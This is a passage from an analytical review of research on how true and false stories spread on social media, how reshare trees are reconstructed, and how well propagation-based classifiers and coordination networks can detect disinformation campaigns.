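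The same holds for larger trees. Raising R₀ makes a large cascade more likely, but among cascades of a given size it leaves the probability of every tree unchanged. Juul adds that cascades from two different models do not match in this way. The Twitter result is therefore what we'd expect if true and false stories spread by much the same process but false ones were more infectious. It doesn't prove that they do, because real users differ in audience and interests, and the model ignores these differences.

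The matched comparison also leaves out the largest false cascades. False cascades of more than 1,649 users had no true cascade to be matched with, and the largest had 46,895 users. True and false cascades had nearly identical shapes up to the 1,649-user limit, but this doesn't show whether the same holds for the biggest falsehoods, which are the ones a platform would most like to catch.

The evidence on speed is less settled than the evidence on shape. Orozco Camacho lists the time to reach a given number of users among the properties that no longer differ after matching. But *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which looked at Chilean Twitter during the 2019 protests and the pandemic, found a difference in speed even though reply trees for false and true content had similar average sizes (457 and 485 users). False content took 2 hours to engage its first 3,000 users,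 compared with 6 hours for true content. The largest false tree had only 3,570 users, so unless the researchers pooled several trees, the comparison must rest on very few false trees.

### What this leaves for a detector

The shape of a story's spread, on its own, helps a detector very little in separating true stories from false ones. Ugander told Stanford News that putting a warning on every story with a long chain of reshares would slow true and false news equally, as would limiting the reach of accounts with big audiences.

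The shape of a cascade could still help detect campaigns. Petitions kept their distinctive shape at equal size, presumably because people share them differently from news. Accounts that reshare on instruction also behave differently from ordinary users, so a campaign might affect a cascade's shape in a way that falsehood doesn't. Neither Vosoughi's team nor Juul and Ugander tested this. The cascades they studied are labelled as true or false, but nobody has labelled which ones had a campaign behind them.

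True and false stories differ in size, but size is a weak signal. A ceiling like the one on text detectors applies here, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (0.134) in place of TV. If we rank the fact-checked posts by final size and treat larger ones as more suspect, the AUC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.134 − 0.134²/2, or about 0.63. In the dataset, where 77% of the true and false posts were false, flagging every post with at least one retweet would give a precision of 84%. In a stream of 10,000 posts where 500 were false, the same rule would flag about 190 false posts and 2,400 true ones, a precision of 7%.

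Every cascade in this dataset with more than 1,649 users and a clear verdict was false, so a much higher cut-off set at that size would flag no true ones. But it would catch only about 1% of the false cascades, and it would have flagged Urbahn's tweet.

Final size also becomes known late. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, a study of a large set of Twitter cascades, gives an average lifetime of about 150 hours for false rumours and 72 for true ones. Much of the spreading happens long before the end. Chuai and Zhao (2020) report in *Anger makes fake news viral online* that new reshares of fake news on the Chinese platform Weibo peak in less than an hour. A detector that waited for the final count would classify a post after most of its audience had seen it. Juul lists as an open question whether we can tell two processes apart while their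 cascades are still growing.

A platform could try to measure infectiousness directly, because it knows how many people have seen a post. Say that 1% of viewers reshare a typical true story and 1.7% reshare a typical false one. After 1,000 views we'd expect 10 reshares for the true story and 17 for the false one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. After 10,000 views we'd expect 100 and 170, which is a large enough difference. But reshare rates also vary among true stories and among false ones, as the figures for politics show, so even a very precise estimate of a story's rate can be weak evidence of whether it is true. Trained classifiers may find useful combinations of features that these comparisons of single features miss.

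### Why platforms deliver stars

Everything so far about depth and breadth assumes that we know who reshared from whom, but Twitter's data did not include this. For each retweet, the data gave the time and the original tweet, but not the copy that the user had seen (Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues, 2018, *#DEBATENIGHT*). If Ana posts something, Ben retweets it, and Carla retweets it after seeing it only through Ben, the data lists Carla as retweeting Ana.

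A tree built from such records connects every resharer directly to the root, forming a star cascade. Its depth is always 1, and its size determines its maximum breadth and structural virality, so its shape provides no information beyond its size.

DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues note in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024, since revised) that Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads typically attribute reshares in the same way. Facebook and Instagram provide only totals. Rizoiu and colleagues point out that a star of n tweets is compatible with (n − 1)! trees, because each resharer could have got the post from anyone who shared it earlier. That is 24 trees for five tweets and 362,880 for ten.

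Vosoughi and colleagues used follower lists to choose among these trees, adapting a method from Goel and colleagues. They put the retweets in time order and looked at whom each user followed. If Carla followed Ana, they left her attached to Ana. If she followed Ben but not Ana, and retweeted after Ben, they moved her to Ben. Twitter supplied only current follower lists, so they had to infer who was following whom at the time of the retweets. The lists showed the order in which followers had arrived, and the dates those followers joined Twitter limited when each could have started following.

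This method is still in use. *Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter*, a study of tweets about the Irish abortion referendum, follows Goel and colleagues' procedure and describes its past performance as very reasonable. But the method assumes that people reshare only what comes from accounts they follow. People also find posts through search, messages from friends and, above all, recommendation feeds. DeVerna and colleagues cite estimates that at least half of the "For You" feed on X comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. If Carla reshares a stranger's post from that feed, the list of accounts she follows won't show where she got it, and will point to the wrong source if she follows someone else who shared it.

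The assumption was probably safer for 2006 to 2016, when the cascades Vosoughi studied spread, than it is now, but it could be wrong even then. For example, if Carla follows both Ana and Ben, the rule picks Ana even if Carla missed Ana's tweet and saw only Ben's.

Platforms hold better records, but even these leave some doubt about who passed a post to whom. Facebook's researchers have linked people according to what they clicked. If Carla clicks on Ben's reshare and then reshares Ana's post, they attach her to Ben. The researchers acknowledged that this rule is unclear when someone clicks on several reshares first. A later collaboration between academics and Meta built about a billion Facebook trees using only whose share button each person pressed, which would attach Carla to Ana. Both rules are defensible, but they produce different trees.

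### Assigning parents by probability

DeVerna and colleagues wanted to know how much these choices matter. They wrote a formula that gives every earlier sharer some chance of being the "parent", meaning the account from which a given user reshared:

p = γ · p(followers) + (1 − γ) · p(recency)

The first term favours accounts with large audiences. It is the candidate's follower count divided by the total for all candidates. The second term favours accounts that shared the post recently. Each candidate gets a weight of Δ^(−α), where Δ is the number of seconds since they shared it, and p(recency) is that weight divided by the sum of all candidates' weights. A higher α favours recent shares more strongly. The researcher chooses γ, between 0 and 1, to set the balance between audience and recency.

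Suppose that Ana has 9,000 followers and posted 100 seconds ago, Ben has 1,000 followers and retweeted her 10 seconds ago, and Carla has just retweeted as well. With α = 2:

- Ana has 9,000 of the 10,000 followers, so her p(followers) is 0.9.
- Her recency weight is 100⁻² = 0.0001 and Ben's is 10⁻² = 0.01, so her p(recency) is 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.01.
- For γ = 0.5, the probability that Carla reshared from Ana is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.455.

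Rizoiu and colleagues had earlier combined follower count and recency differently. They multiplied the follower count by a recency factor that shrinks very slowly, losing only about 7% in the first 100 seconds. The table shows the results of each rule for the same three people.

| Rule | Probability that Carla reshared from Ana |
| --- | --- |
| Star, as the platform supplies it | 1 |
| Follower lists, if Carla follows Ana | 1 |
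| Follower lists, if Carla follows only Ben | 0 |
| DeVerna and colleagues, γ = 0.25 | 0.232 |
| DeVerna and colleagues, γ = 0.5 | 0.455 |
| DeVerna and colleagues, γ = 0.75 | 0.677 |
| Rizoiu and colleagues | 0.894 |

We have no record of what Carla saw, so we can't confirm that any of these numbers is right. DeVerna and colleagues state that their formula is not more accurate than follower lists. They use it to see how much the results change under different assumptions.

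### How much the trees change

For this test they returned to Vosoughi's Twitter data. Of the 126,000 or so cascades, 84,221 had no retweets and so no tree to reconstruct. Another 1,242 lacked follower counts. Nearly a third of the remaining 40,839 had a single retweet, which must have come from the original tweet. That left 28,062 cascades, or 22% of the total, whose shape was uncertain.

DeVerna and colleagues redrew each of these 100 times at each of nine settings, combining three values of γ with three of α. They measured the similarity between two trees as the number of links in both trees divided by the number in at least one. For cascades of more than about 100 nodes, similarity was below 0.2 on average, and with γ = 0.25 it fell below 0.1. Two trees with 100 links each would score about 0.2 if they shared 33 links.

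Part of this disagreement comes from the random draws. If Carla has a 23% chance of being attached to Ana and a 77% chance of being attached to Ben, two draws at the same setting will give her different parents 36% of the time, and a large cascade has hundreds of possible parents instead of two. Trees from the same setting differed from each other about as much as they differed from the follower-based ones. The overlap figures are good evidence that we can't trust individual links in a large tree, but they don't show which rule is best. A tree could also have roughly the right depth even if most of its links were wrong.

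The team therefore also compared the trees' overall shape. They paired up ten ways of drawing the trees (nine settings plus follower lists) and compared each of the 45 pairs on depth, maximum breadth and structural virality. Of these 135 comparisons, 122 showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Giving recency more weight produced deeper and narrower trees, as expected. With tens of thousands of cascades, even quite small differences count as significant, so the result is better evidence that the method affects the trees' shape than of how large the effect is.

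These results don't affect some of Vosoughi's findings. The number and times of retweets come directly from the platform, so false stories got more retweets and reached a given number of users sooner, however we draw the trees. The findings about depth, breadth and structural virality are less secure because they depend on the shape of the trees.

The size-matched comparison is also vulnerable to reconstruction errors. Juul and Ugander could match sizes reliably, because size is a count, but the shapes they compared came from follower-based trees. If true and false cascades of the same size do differ in shape, poor reconstruction could have hidden the difference. It could also have created a false difference, since the people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, and a rule based on followers may produce different errors for them. DeVerna and colleagues pooled true and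 false stories in their tests, so their results don't show whether either problem occurred. Repeating the size matching at each of their nine settings would be a fairly easy way to check.

The petitions are again some reassurance, because their distinctive shape was also visible in follower-based trees. I expect a large difference between true and false stories would have been visible too, but a small one may well have been lost.

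### Who looks influential

Star cascades also misrepresent who spread a story, which matters when looking for the accounts behind a campaign. They credit every reshare to the original poster. DeVerna and colleagues used 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week before the 2022 US midterm elections to rank accounts by the number of reshares they had triggered, and compared the ranking from stars with the rankings from reconstructed trees. The correlation was 0.19 to 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the top 5% of accounts overlapped by around 10%. On Bluesky, with 4,710 cascades from March 2024, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.61.

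The star, which links every reshare directly to the original post, doesn't show when an account has picked up an obscure post and passed it to a large audience. That account may look important in the reconstructed tree, but partly because the formula gives more weight to accounts with many followers. Methods that use only which accounts reshared the same posts, and when, avoid this problem because they don't depend on who got a post from whom.

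### Weibo and Facebook

Evidence from other platforms is mixed. Chuai and Zhao compared 22,479 fake and 10,000 true news items that spread on Weibo between 2011 and 2016. The fake items had higher structural virality. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between fake and true news was 0.159, somewhat larger than the 0.107 that Vosoughi and colleagues found on Twitter. Chuai and Zhao attribute the greater spread of fake news to anger, which was more common in the fake items and was associated with more reshares.

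But they did not match the items by size for this comparison, and the two groups were collected differently. An official Weibo committee had labelled the fake items after they had spread widely, while the true ones came from verified users. Verified users tend to have large audiences, which favours broad, shallow trees whether or not a story is true. Size clearly mattered too, since about 97% of the items with fewer than ten reshares had a structural virality below 2, the limit for a star.

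Vosoughi and colleagues report in a note that an earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours, by Friggeri and colleagues, found little difference in depth between true and false rumours, and that the true ones got more shares each. They don't consider the result definitive, because the sample was smaller and predates the rise of false news after 2013. But the larger size of false cascades, the most secure of the Twitter findings, may not hold on every platform.

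## Propagation classifiers on benchmark datasets

A cascade's size, depth or speed alone separates true stories from false ones poorly. A propagation classifier, a program trained to label a post from its cascade, can combine many such measurements, and the best ones label up to 96% of posts correctly on standard test sets. Much of that accuracy seems to come from the text of the posts and replies, from information about the accounts, or from the way researchers built the tests. None of the standard test sets has labels for campaigns, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well a classifier would find one.

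### Hand-made features and tree kernels

The earliest classifiers used features that researchers chose by hand, such as the number of reshares, the average follower count of the people resharing, or the share of replies containing a question mark. A standard program then learned which combinations went with which label. One popular choice was a decision tree, which classifies a post using a series of yes-or-no questions like "Does the author have more than 500 followers?"

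A list of totals loses the record of who answered whom. Ma, Gao and Wong (2017), in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*, therefore compared whole trees with each other. Their method, a tree kernel, starts by scoring the similarity of two posts from different trees:

f = e^(−t) × [α · E + (1 − α) · J]

E compares the two accounts, J compares the words, and α sets the balance between them. J is the number of words and two-word phrases that appear in both posts, divided by the number that appear in at least one. "Is this true" and "this is not true" share three of their four different words and none of their five different two-word phrases, so J is 3/9, or 0.33. (The paper defines E as a distance, which is largest for the least similar accounts, so it presumably has to be converted before the formula makes sense.)

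The remaining term, t, is the difference between how long after their source posts the two posts appeared. If we measure time in hours, and one reply came after one hour and the other after three, the similarity shrinks to e^(−2), or 14%, of what it would otherwise be. Ma and colleagues included this term because an early question may be a sign of a false rumour, while the same question much later may only mean that the rumour is still unresolved.

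The method then matches every post with its most similar counterpart in the other tree and compares the replies below the matched pair. Similar replies multiply the pair's score. Two trees therefore score as most alike when similar accounts had similar exchanges at similar times. An extended version also compares the paths from the source posts to each matched pair. A standard classifier labels a new post using its tree's similarity to every tree in the training data.

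On the Twitter15 dataset, where four labels are about equally common, the extended version was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Without account data it scored 69.7%. A simple classifier that used all the words in a tree but ignored its structure scored 54.8%, so structure and timing may add up to 15 points. Some of that gain could instead come from the more flexible way of comparing texts. Ma and colleagues did not test structure without the words.

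### Recursive networks and graph networks

In 2018 the same three researchers replaced the kernel with a recursive neural network. It works through the tree one post at a time, combining the words of each post with a running summary of the posts below or above it. In *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), Bian, Xiao and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the last posts in each branch, which often add little information.

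A graph network updates its representations of all the posts at once, using each post's neighbours. *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (Monti, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) describes one for Twitter in which two tweets are neighbours if one tweet's author follows the other's or if the story probably passed between them. The network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Its inputs include the text, the users' profiles and activity, and the times of the tweets.

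Bian and colleagues' network, Bi-GCN, is simpler and has become a common baseline. A tree of four posts can show how it works. Post 0 is the source, posts 1 and 2 reply to it, and post 3 replies to post 1 with the word "fake".

The network represents each post by 5,000 numbers, one for each of the 5,000 highest-scoring words in the dataset. We'll follow only the number for "fake", which is 1 for post 3 and 0 for the others. (The real numbers also depend on how rare a word is.) The adjacency matrix records the replies, with a 1 wherever the post in that row answers the post in that column:

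| | Post 0 | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One layer of the network computes

H₁ = σ(Â X W₀)

X holds the features, with one row per post. Â is the adjacency matrix with 1s down the diagonal, so that every post keeps some of its own features, and scaled so that posts with many links don't get huge values. Multiplying Â by X mixes each post's features with its neighbours'. W₀ is a table of weights that the network learns in training and uses to condense each post's 5,000 numbers into 64. The function σ turns negative results into zero.

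Bi-GCN makes two separate passes. In the top-down pass, each post takes in features from the post it answers. In the bottom-up pass, which uses the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, each post takes in features from its replies. The table follows "fake" through two layers of each pass, leaving out W and σ.

| | Start | Bottom-up, layer 1 | Bottom-up, layer 2 | Top-down, layer 1 | Top-down, layer 2 |
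| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post 0 (source) | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The bottom-up pass carries the accusation to the source post, while the top-down pass leaves it in place and weakens it. After each layer, the network also attaches the source post's features to every other post, which improved accuracy on all the datasets that Bian and colleagues tried. It then averages over all the posts in each pass (pooling), joins the two averages, converts them into a probability for each label, and outputs the most probable label. During training, the program deletes a random 20% of the links in each round so that the network can't just memorise the trees.

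Bi-GCN's only features are words. It doesn't use follower counts or posting times, and the propagation tree only determines which words the network mixes together. This makes it closer to a classifier of comment-thread text, although people often cite it as evidence for detection from patterns of spread.

This table gives the accuracy of each generation of classifier and the score Bi-GCN got when Cui and Jia of Beijing Jiaotong University reran it.

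| Method | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Decision tree on hand-made features (2011) | 45.4% | 47.3% | 83.1% |
| Tree kernel (2017) | 75.0% | 73.2% | not run |
| Recursive network (2018) | 72.3% | 73.7% | 90.8% |
| Bi-GCN (2020) | 88.6% | 88.0% | 96.1% |
| Bi-GCN, run again | 84.4% | 88.0% | 94.2% |

The recursive network did slightly worse than the older kernel on Twitter15. On Weibo, even the decision tree from 2011 was right 83% of the time, which suggests the dataset is easy.

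### What the datasets label

Researchers have reused the same few datasets for years. Ma and colleagues built Twitter15 and Twitter16 from two older collections for their 2017 paper. PHEME consists of tweets about five breaking news events from 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. The Weibo dataset dates from 2016.

| Dataset | Source posts | Average responses or posts per source | Labels |
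| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | 223 | 374 non-rumours, 370 false, 372 true and 374 unverified rumours |
| Twitter16 | 818 | 251 | 205 non-rumours, 205 false, 205 true and 203 unverified rumours |
| PHEME (five events) | 5,802 | 18 | 1,972 rumours, 3,830 non-rumours |
| Weibo | 4,664 | 816 | 2,313 rumours, 2,351 non-rumours |

The labels in all four datasets show whether a post is a rumour or whether a rumour is true, but not whether a machine wrote the post or whether the accounts spreading it were working together. For example, posts from the imitation local newspapers that the Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter would mostly count as non-rumours, because the headlines were real. The datasets are also older than ChatGPT, so they contain hardly any text of the kind campaigns can now generate.

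The word "rumour" means different things in different datasets. In PHEME, journalists marked posts as rumours whether or not the claims turned out to be true. According to Xie and Wang, the rumours in the Weibo dataset come from the platform's official record of false information, and the non-rumours are a random selection of posts that nobody had reported. A classifier can do well on the Weibo dataset by telling controversial claims from everyday chatter. Bian and colleagues call the same two groups "false rumours" and "true rumours", which makes the task sound harder than it is.

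The Twitter sets also leave out nearly everything an ordinary detector would process. Ma and colleagues kept only popular tweets, and the smallest tree in Twitter15 has 55 posts. Very few trees on Twitter grow that large. The average Twitter15 tree covers 1,337 hours, or eight weeks. By then, a fact-checker may well have published a verdict, and people may be linking to it in the replies.

### How much accuracy survives without text

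Some researchers have deliberately removed the text. Monti and colleagues collected 158,951 cascades that spread 1,084 fact-checked claims on Twitter between 2013 and 2018. Their network had an AUC of 0.927 when it used all of its inputs and all the cascades that linked to an article (141 on average). It had an AUC of 0.883 when it used a single cascade and no tweet text.

Removing the tweet text raised the single-cascade score by 4%. The 15 most shared articles accounted for a fifth of the cascades, and tweets about the same article tend to use the same words, so the network had probably been memorising those words. Without the text, it still used a lot of information about the accounts, including location, language, follower counts, who followed whom, and the wording of users' profile descriptions. People who shared false stories and people who shared true ones formed two fairly distinct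 communities in this data, and the network's internal representation of users separated them too. The network may therefore have learned to identify users who spread falsehoods more than the patterns by which falsehoods spread, which would make it harder for it to recognise a campaign that used fresh accounts or got its message into a trustworthy community.

The score of 0.883 also applies only to cascades of at least six tweets. There were 5,976 of these, less than 4% of the total.

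Toussaint (2022), in *Content-agnostic cascade-wise ranking of Fake News on Online Social Media*, repeated this kind of test on FakeNewsNet, a public collection of political and celebrity stories, and got lower scores. Both methods used account data, and a graph network without text had an AUC of 0.73. A random forest, a simpler method that takes a vote among many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.79 using hand-made features.

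Bad labels may explain part of the drop. Toussaint checked a sample of cascades and found that 24% had the wrong label, all of them true posts marked as false. The collection gives a tweet the label of the story it links to, so someone who shares a fact-check to correct a false claim can be labelled as spreading that claim.

Meyers, Weiss and Spanakis (2020), in *Fake News Detection on Twitter Using Propagation Structures*, report classifying 657 political stories from the same collection with 87% accuracy without using text. Using only two features, the average follower count of the people involved and the time between the first and last tweet about a story, gave 81%. That time averaged 1,338 days for true stories and 321 days for false ones.

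No news story spreads continuously for three and a half years. Meyers and colleagues found their tweets by searching for keywords from headlines, and they acknowledge that some searches were far too broad. The search for a false story about the politician Sid Miller, for example, returned a tweet from five years before the story existed. True stories may have had headlines with more common words, in which case the most useful "propagation" feature partly measured how common those words were. The study's trees were also star cascades, so the classifier learned nothing about chains of sharing.

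*Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks reliably reveals disinformation news* (Pierri, Piccardi and Ceri, 2020) comes closest to testing structure alone, as it used no text or account data. It represented each news article as a network of everyone who had tweeted the link, with a connection wherever one user had reshared, quoted, mentioned or answered another. Standard classifiers reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.93 using seven measurements of each network, such as the number of separate pieces and how often a user's contacts also interacted with each other. Results were worst for networks with fewer than 100 users, which made up more than half of the total.

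These networks merge all the cascades for an article, so the result doesn't carry over to a single cascade. The labels also depend only on the publisher, with every article from a site on a list of disinformation outlets counted as disinformation and every article from a trusted outlet as reliable. Articles from trusted outlets had many more separate cascades, which Pierri and colleagues attribute to those outlets' larger audiences. A classifier could use that difference to identify articles from large outlets without detecting any sign of deception.

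The results barely changed when the two most prolific disinformation sites in the data, Breitbart and PoliticusUSA, were left out, or when left-leaning and right-leaning outlets were analyzed separately. A harder test would compare disinformation sites with honest local papers that have equally small audiences.

| Study | What the classifier judged | What it used instead of text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
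| Monti and colleagues | One cascade of six tweets or more | Accounts, follower links, times, tree | AUC 0.883 |
| Toussaint | One cascade of seven retweets or more | Accounts, tree | AUC 0.79 |
| Meyers and colleagues | All tweets found for a story | Follower counts, times, totals | Accuracy 87% |
| Pierri and colleagues | All tweets linking to an article | Network structure only | AUC 0.75–0.93 |

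A classifier can score well above chance without the text if it has data on the accounts or on every post about a story. None of the four results comes from the shape of a single cascade. I expect a classifier using only that shape to score much lower, because true and false cascades of equal size differ little in shape.

### Shallow trees and invented replies

The designs of the recursive network and Bi-GCN assume that discussions run deep, with people supporting or denying what someone else has just claimed. Cui and Jia (2024), in *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*, checked this in Twitter15, Twitter16 and two Weibo datasets. Between 64% and 78% of replies answered the source post directly, and only 6% to 11% of those direct replies got any replies themselves. Two larger collections, each with over 200,000 popular posts, had similar reply patterns. These figures cover only replies and comments,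 not chains of reshares.

Cui and Jia then deleted a growing share of the direct replies that nobody had answered and ran Bi-GCN on what remained. Its accuracy held steady or rose slightly. By their count, such replies make up between 57% and 73% of all replies, so the classifier did not need most of the replies in a tree. They suggest that the useful information is in the few replies that start an argument. That seems plausible, but the source post also stayed in every tree, and much of the accuracy may have come from its text.

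In *Structure-aware Propagation Generation with Large Language Models for Fake News Detection*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report figures that help to separate these explanations. They ran several kinds of classifier on PHEME and on another set of 1,154 tweets.

| Classifier | Twitter set | PHEME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, a language model that classifies text | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| dEFEND, which uses the text and the comments but no tree | 75.1% | 83.2% |
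| Bi-GCN | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| RAGCL, Cui and Jia's own method | 84.1% | 84.8% |

On the Twitter set, Bi-GCN, which uses the comment tree, scores nearly 8 points higher than a model that uses comments without a tree. On PHEME, it scores half a point lower than dEFEND and less than a point higher than BERT. PHEME's trees average only 18 comments, which may not give the model enough structure to learn from, and most real posts get even fewer comments.

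Chen and colleagues mainly aimed to handle incomplete trees, which are common because platforms limit data collection and users delete posts. Their system, StruSP, uses a language model to generate replies to replace the missing ones. They train the model on real trees. They list a tree's posts in order, once level by level and once branch by branch, hide a post, and have the model predict its text and which earlier post it answers. The trained model then adds 30 replies to an incomplete tree, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

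StruSP raised RAGCL's accuracy from 84.1% to 85.4% on the Twitter set and from 84.8% to 87.8% on PHEME. Without the special training, the invented replies made RAGCL slightly worse than it was with no additions. The enlarged trees were also similar in shape to real ones, with an average maximum depth of 3.99 (3.56 for real trees) and an average maximum breadth of 13.72 (14.17 for real trees).

However, an invented reply can't contain new evidence. When residents of Yichang answered the false flood report, they supplied facts that only people there could know. A language model can only predict what such people would write. The gain must come from information the model learned in training about the world or about how people usually react to false claims, and that information could mislead the classifier when a claim is surprising but true. StruSP uses text throughout, so it doesn't help a method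 that avoids reading posts. It does show that a small language model can produce reply trees that look real by the usual measurements, and an operator could do the same.

### New events, later dates and other platforms

Benchmark papers usually divide their data into training and test sets at random. This is a serious problem for datasets built around events, because a classifier can get the right answer by recognising the event. Ma and colleagues gave each source tweet the label of its event, reversing it if the tweet denied the claim, so most tweets about one event have the same label. Tweets about the same event also share names and phrases. Suppose a dataset contains five tweets about one event and a random fifth of the data becomes the test set. If one of the five lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

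Bian and colleagues split their data randomly into training and test sets. Wu and Hooi showed in 2022 that the accuracy of leading classifiers on Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME falls steeply when all tweets about an event must be in the same set. In 2023 Mu and colleagues found that random splits also overstate accuracy compared with training on older posts and testing on newer ones. The stricter tests are the relevant ones for a platform, because most future rumours will be about events that aren't in the training data.

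Monti and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by keeping all the cascades for an article together in either the training set or the test set. They also tested their network on the latest 20% of articles after training it on the rest. For whole articles, performance declined slightly once the gap between training and test dates passed 180 days. For single cascades, performance fell by only 4% after 260 days.

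This is much better than the results for classifiers that depend on words, perhaps because communities of users change more slowly than the news does. But the evidence is noisy, because each test period contained 73 articles on average and about 17% of articles in the dataset were false, so each score depends on roughly a dozen false articles. The advantage would also disappear if a campaign opened new accounts every few months.

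Results on other platforms are erratic. Chen and colleagues trained RAGCL on English tweets and tested it on rumours from Weibo that they had translated into English. It was right 89.5% of the time after training on their Twitter set and 73.2% after training on PHEME. The first figure is higher than its accuracy on Twitter itself, probably because the Weibo test was easier. StruSP raised the two figures to 92.3% and 82.7%. The 16-point gap between RAGCL's two results means that one good transfer result does not guarantee another.

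Toussaint's transfer test was closer to practical use. The random forest, trained on FakeNewsNet, ranked 228 cascades from MuMiN, a multilingual collection, so that fact-checkers could start with the most suspicious. Of the top 50, 55% were false, compared with 40% in a random order. That saves a fact-checker some time, but it is far below the scores above 90% in benchmark tables.

### The first hours

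To test early detection, Ma and colleagues hid all posts after a deadline and found that the extended tree kernel reached 75% accuracy on Twitter15 within 24 hours, the same as with the full eight weeks of data. Bian and colleagues report that Bi-GCN is fairly accurate very soon after the source post. This isn't surprising, because Bi-GCN uses words and the text of the source post is available from the start.

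Monti and colleagues give the most detailed figures for a method that makes use of how posts spread. Their network improved sharply in the hour after the first tweet, and its AUC for whole articles was above 0.9 after about two hours. For single cascades, the network stopped improving after about seven hours.

By then, however, the average cascade had reached 91% of its size at 24 hours, the cutoff for all cascades. A platform that waited for the best possible verdict could prevent only the last 9% of reshares. Judging whole articles is more useful because the classifier could flag an article after two hours, and other users will go on posting the same link all day. This doesn't work if a campaign spreads a message with no common link.

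None of these tests measures how well a classifier works in the first few minutes, and the shortest interval that Monti and colleagues tried was an hour. Yet more than 80 people reposted Keith Urbahn's tweet about bin Laden within one minute. Most posts, by contrast, may never reach the six tweets that the network needs.

### One campaign cascade in a thousand

Suppose, generously, that a platform has 1,000,000 cascades, 1,000 of which belong to campaigns, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

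- It correctly flags 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 cascades.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990.
- Of the 10,790 flagged cascades, 800 belong to campaigns, so the precision is 7.4%.

Assuming one poster per cascade, about 93% of the people whose posts the classifier flagged would have had no part in a campaign. If the platform's staff spent ten minutes checking each flag, they would need about 1,800 hours to find the 800 cascades that did belong to one.

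The benchmark scores don't suggest that current classifiers would do better. On the balanced Weibo dataset, Bi-GCN caught 96.4% of the rumours with a precision of 96.1%, so it wrongly flagged about 4% of the non-rumours. If it did as well at detecting campaigns, it would catch 964 of the 1,000 campaign cascades and wrongly flag about 39,000 others, giving a precision of around 2.4%.

With 800 true positives, a detector could wrongly flag at most 800 of the 999,000 ordinary cascades, or 0.08%, and still reach 50% precision. The usual datasets are too small to show whether any classifier is that good. Weibo has 2,351 non-rumours, so a classifier that met this standard would wrongly flag about two of them and would be hard to distinguish from one that wrongly flagged five. Twitter16 has only 205 non-rumours, so a single mistake there gives a false positive rate of 0.5%.

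A platform could choose a stricter cut-off, though it would then miss more campaign cascades. If a detector caught only 20% of campaign cascades but wrongly flagged just 0.01% of ordinary ones, it would flag about 300 cascades, two thirds of them from campaigns. This would be quite useful, because one confirmed cascade can lead investigators to the accounts behind it. We can't tell from AUC whether a classifier has such a cut-off, because AUC averages over all possible cut-offs, and most of them would flag far too many cascades to be useful.

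Some researchers have started to take rarity into account. In *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025), Cui and Jia criticise treating rumours and non-rumours as equally common, and propose looking for rumours as anomalies among many ordinary claims. Toussaint addresses the problem by giving fact-checkers a ranking instead of labels, so that a person makes every decision.

Evidence from related cascades can also reduce mistakes. In *A Unified Graph-Based Approach to Disinformation Detection Using Contextual and Semantic Relations*, Paraschiv, Salamanos and colleagues (2022) studied 46,409 cascades from the 2016 US election, each reshared by at least 100 people. They connected cascades that had users or content in common and gave these connections to a graph network. This network was 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of network classifying each cascade alone.

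Paraschiv and colleagues labelled each cascade by whether the page it linked to was fake, so they measured an improvement in recognising fake pages. Their collection includes about 35,500 tweets from 822 accounts that Twitter had identified as state-sponsored, so they could also have tested whether the network could find a campaign.

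## Finding accounts that act together across many posts

Many campaign posts get too few reshares for a classifier to identify them from a single cascade, but the same accounts keep resharing them. Two strangers may well reshare the same obscure post once, but they are very unlikely to both reshare thirty such posts in a month.

Rewording the posts with a language model does little to hide such a pattern. Investigators look for it by building coordination networks, which link accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain. (How well this works when language models run the accounts is a question for experiments with planted campaigns.)

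### From a shared behaviour to a group

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method. They assume that ordinary users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that would look suspicious if several accounts had it in common, such as resharing the same posts.
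2. Build a profile of each account from that behaviour, for example a list of the posts it reshared. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Measure how similar each pair of profiles is.
4. Keep only the strongest links.
5. Find the clusters in the network that remains.

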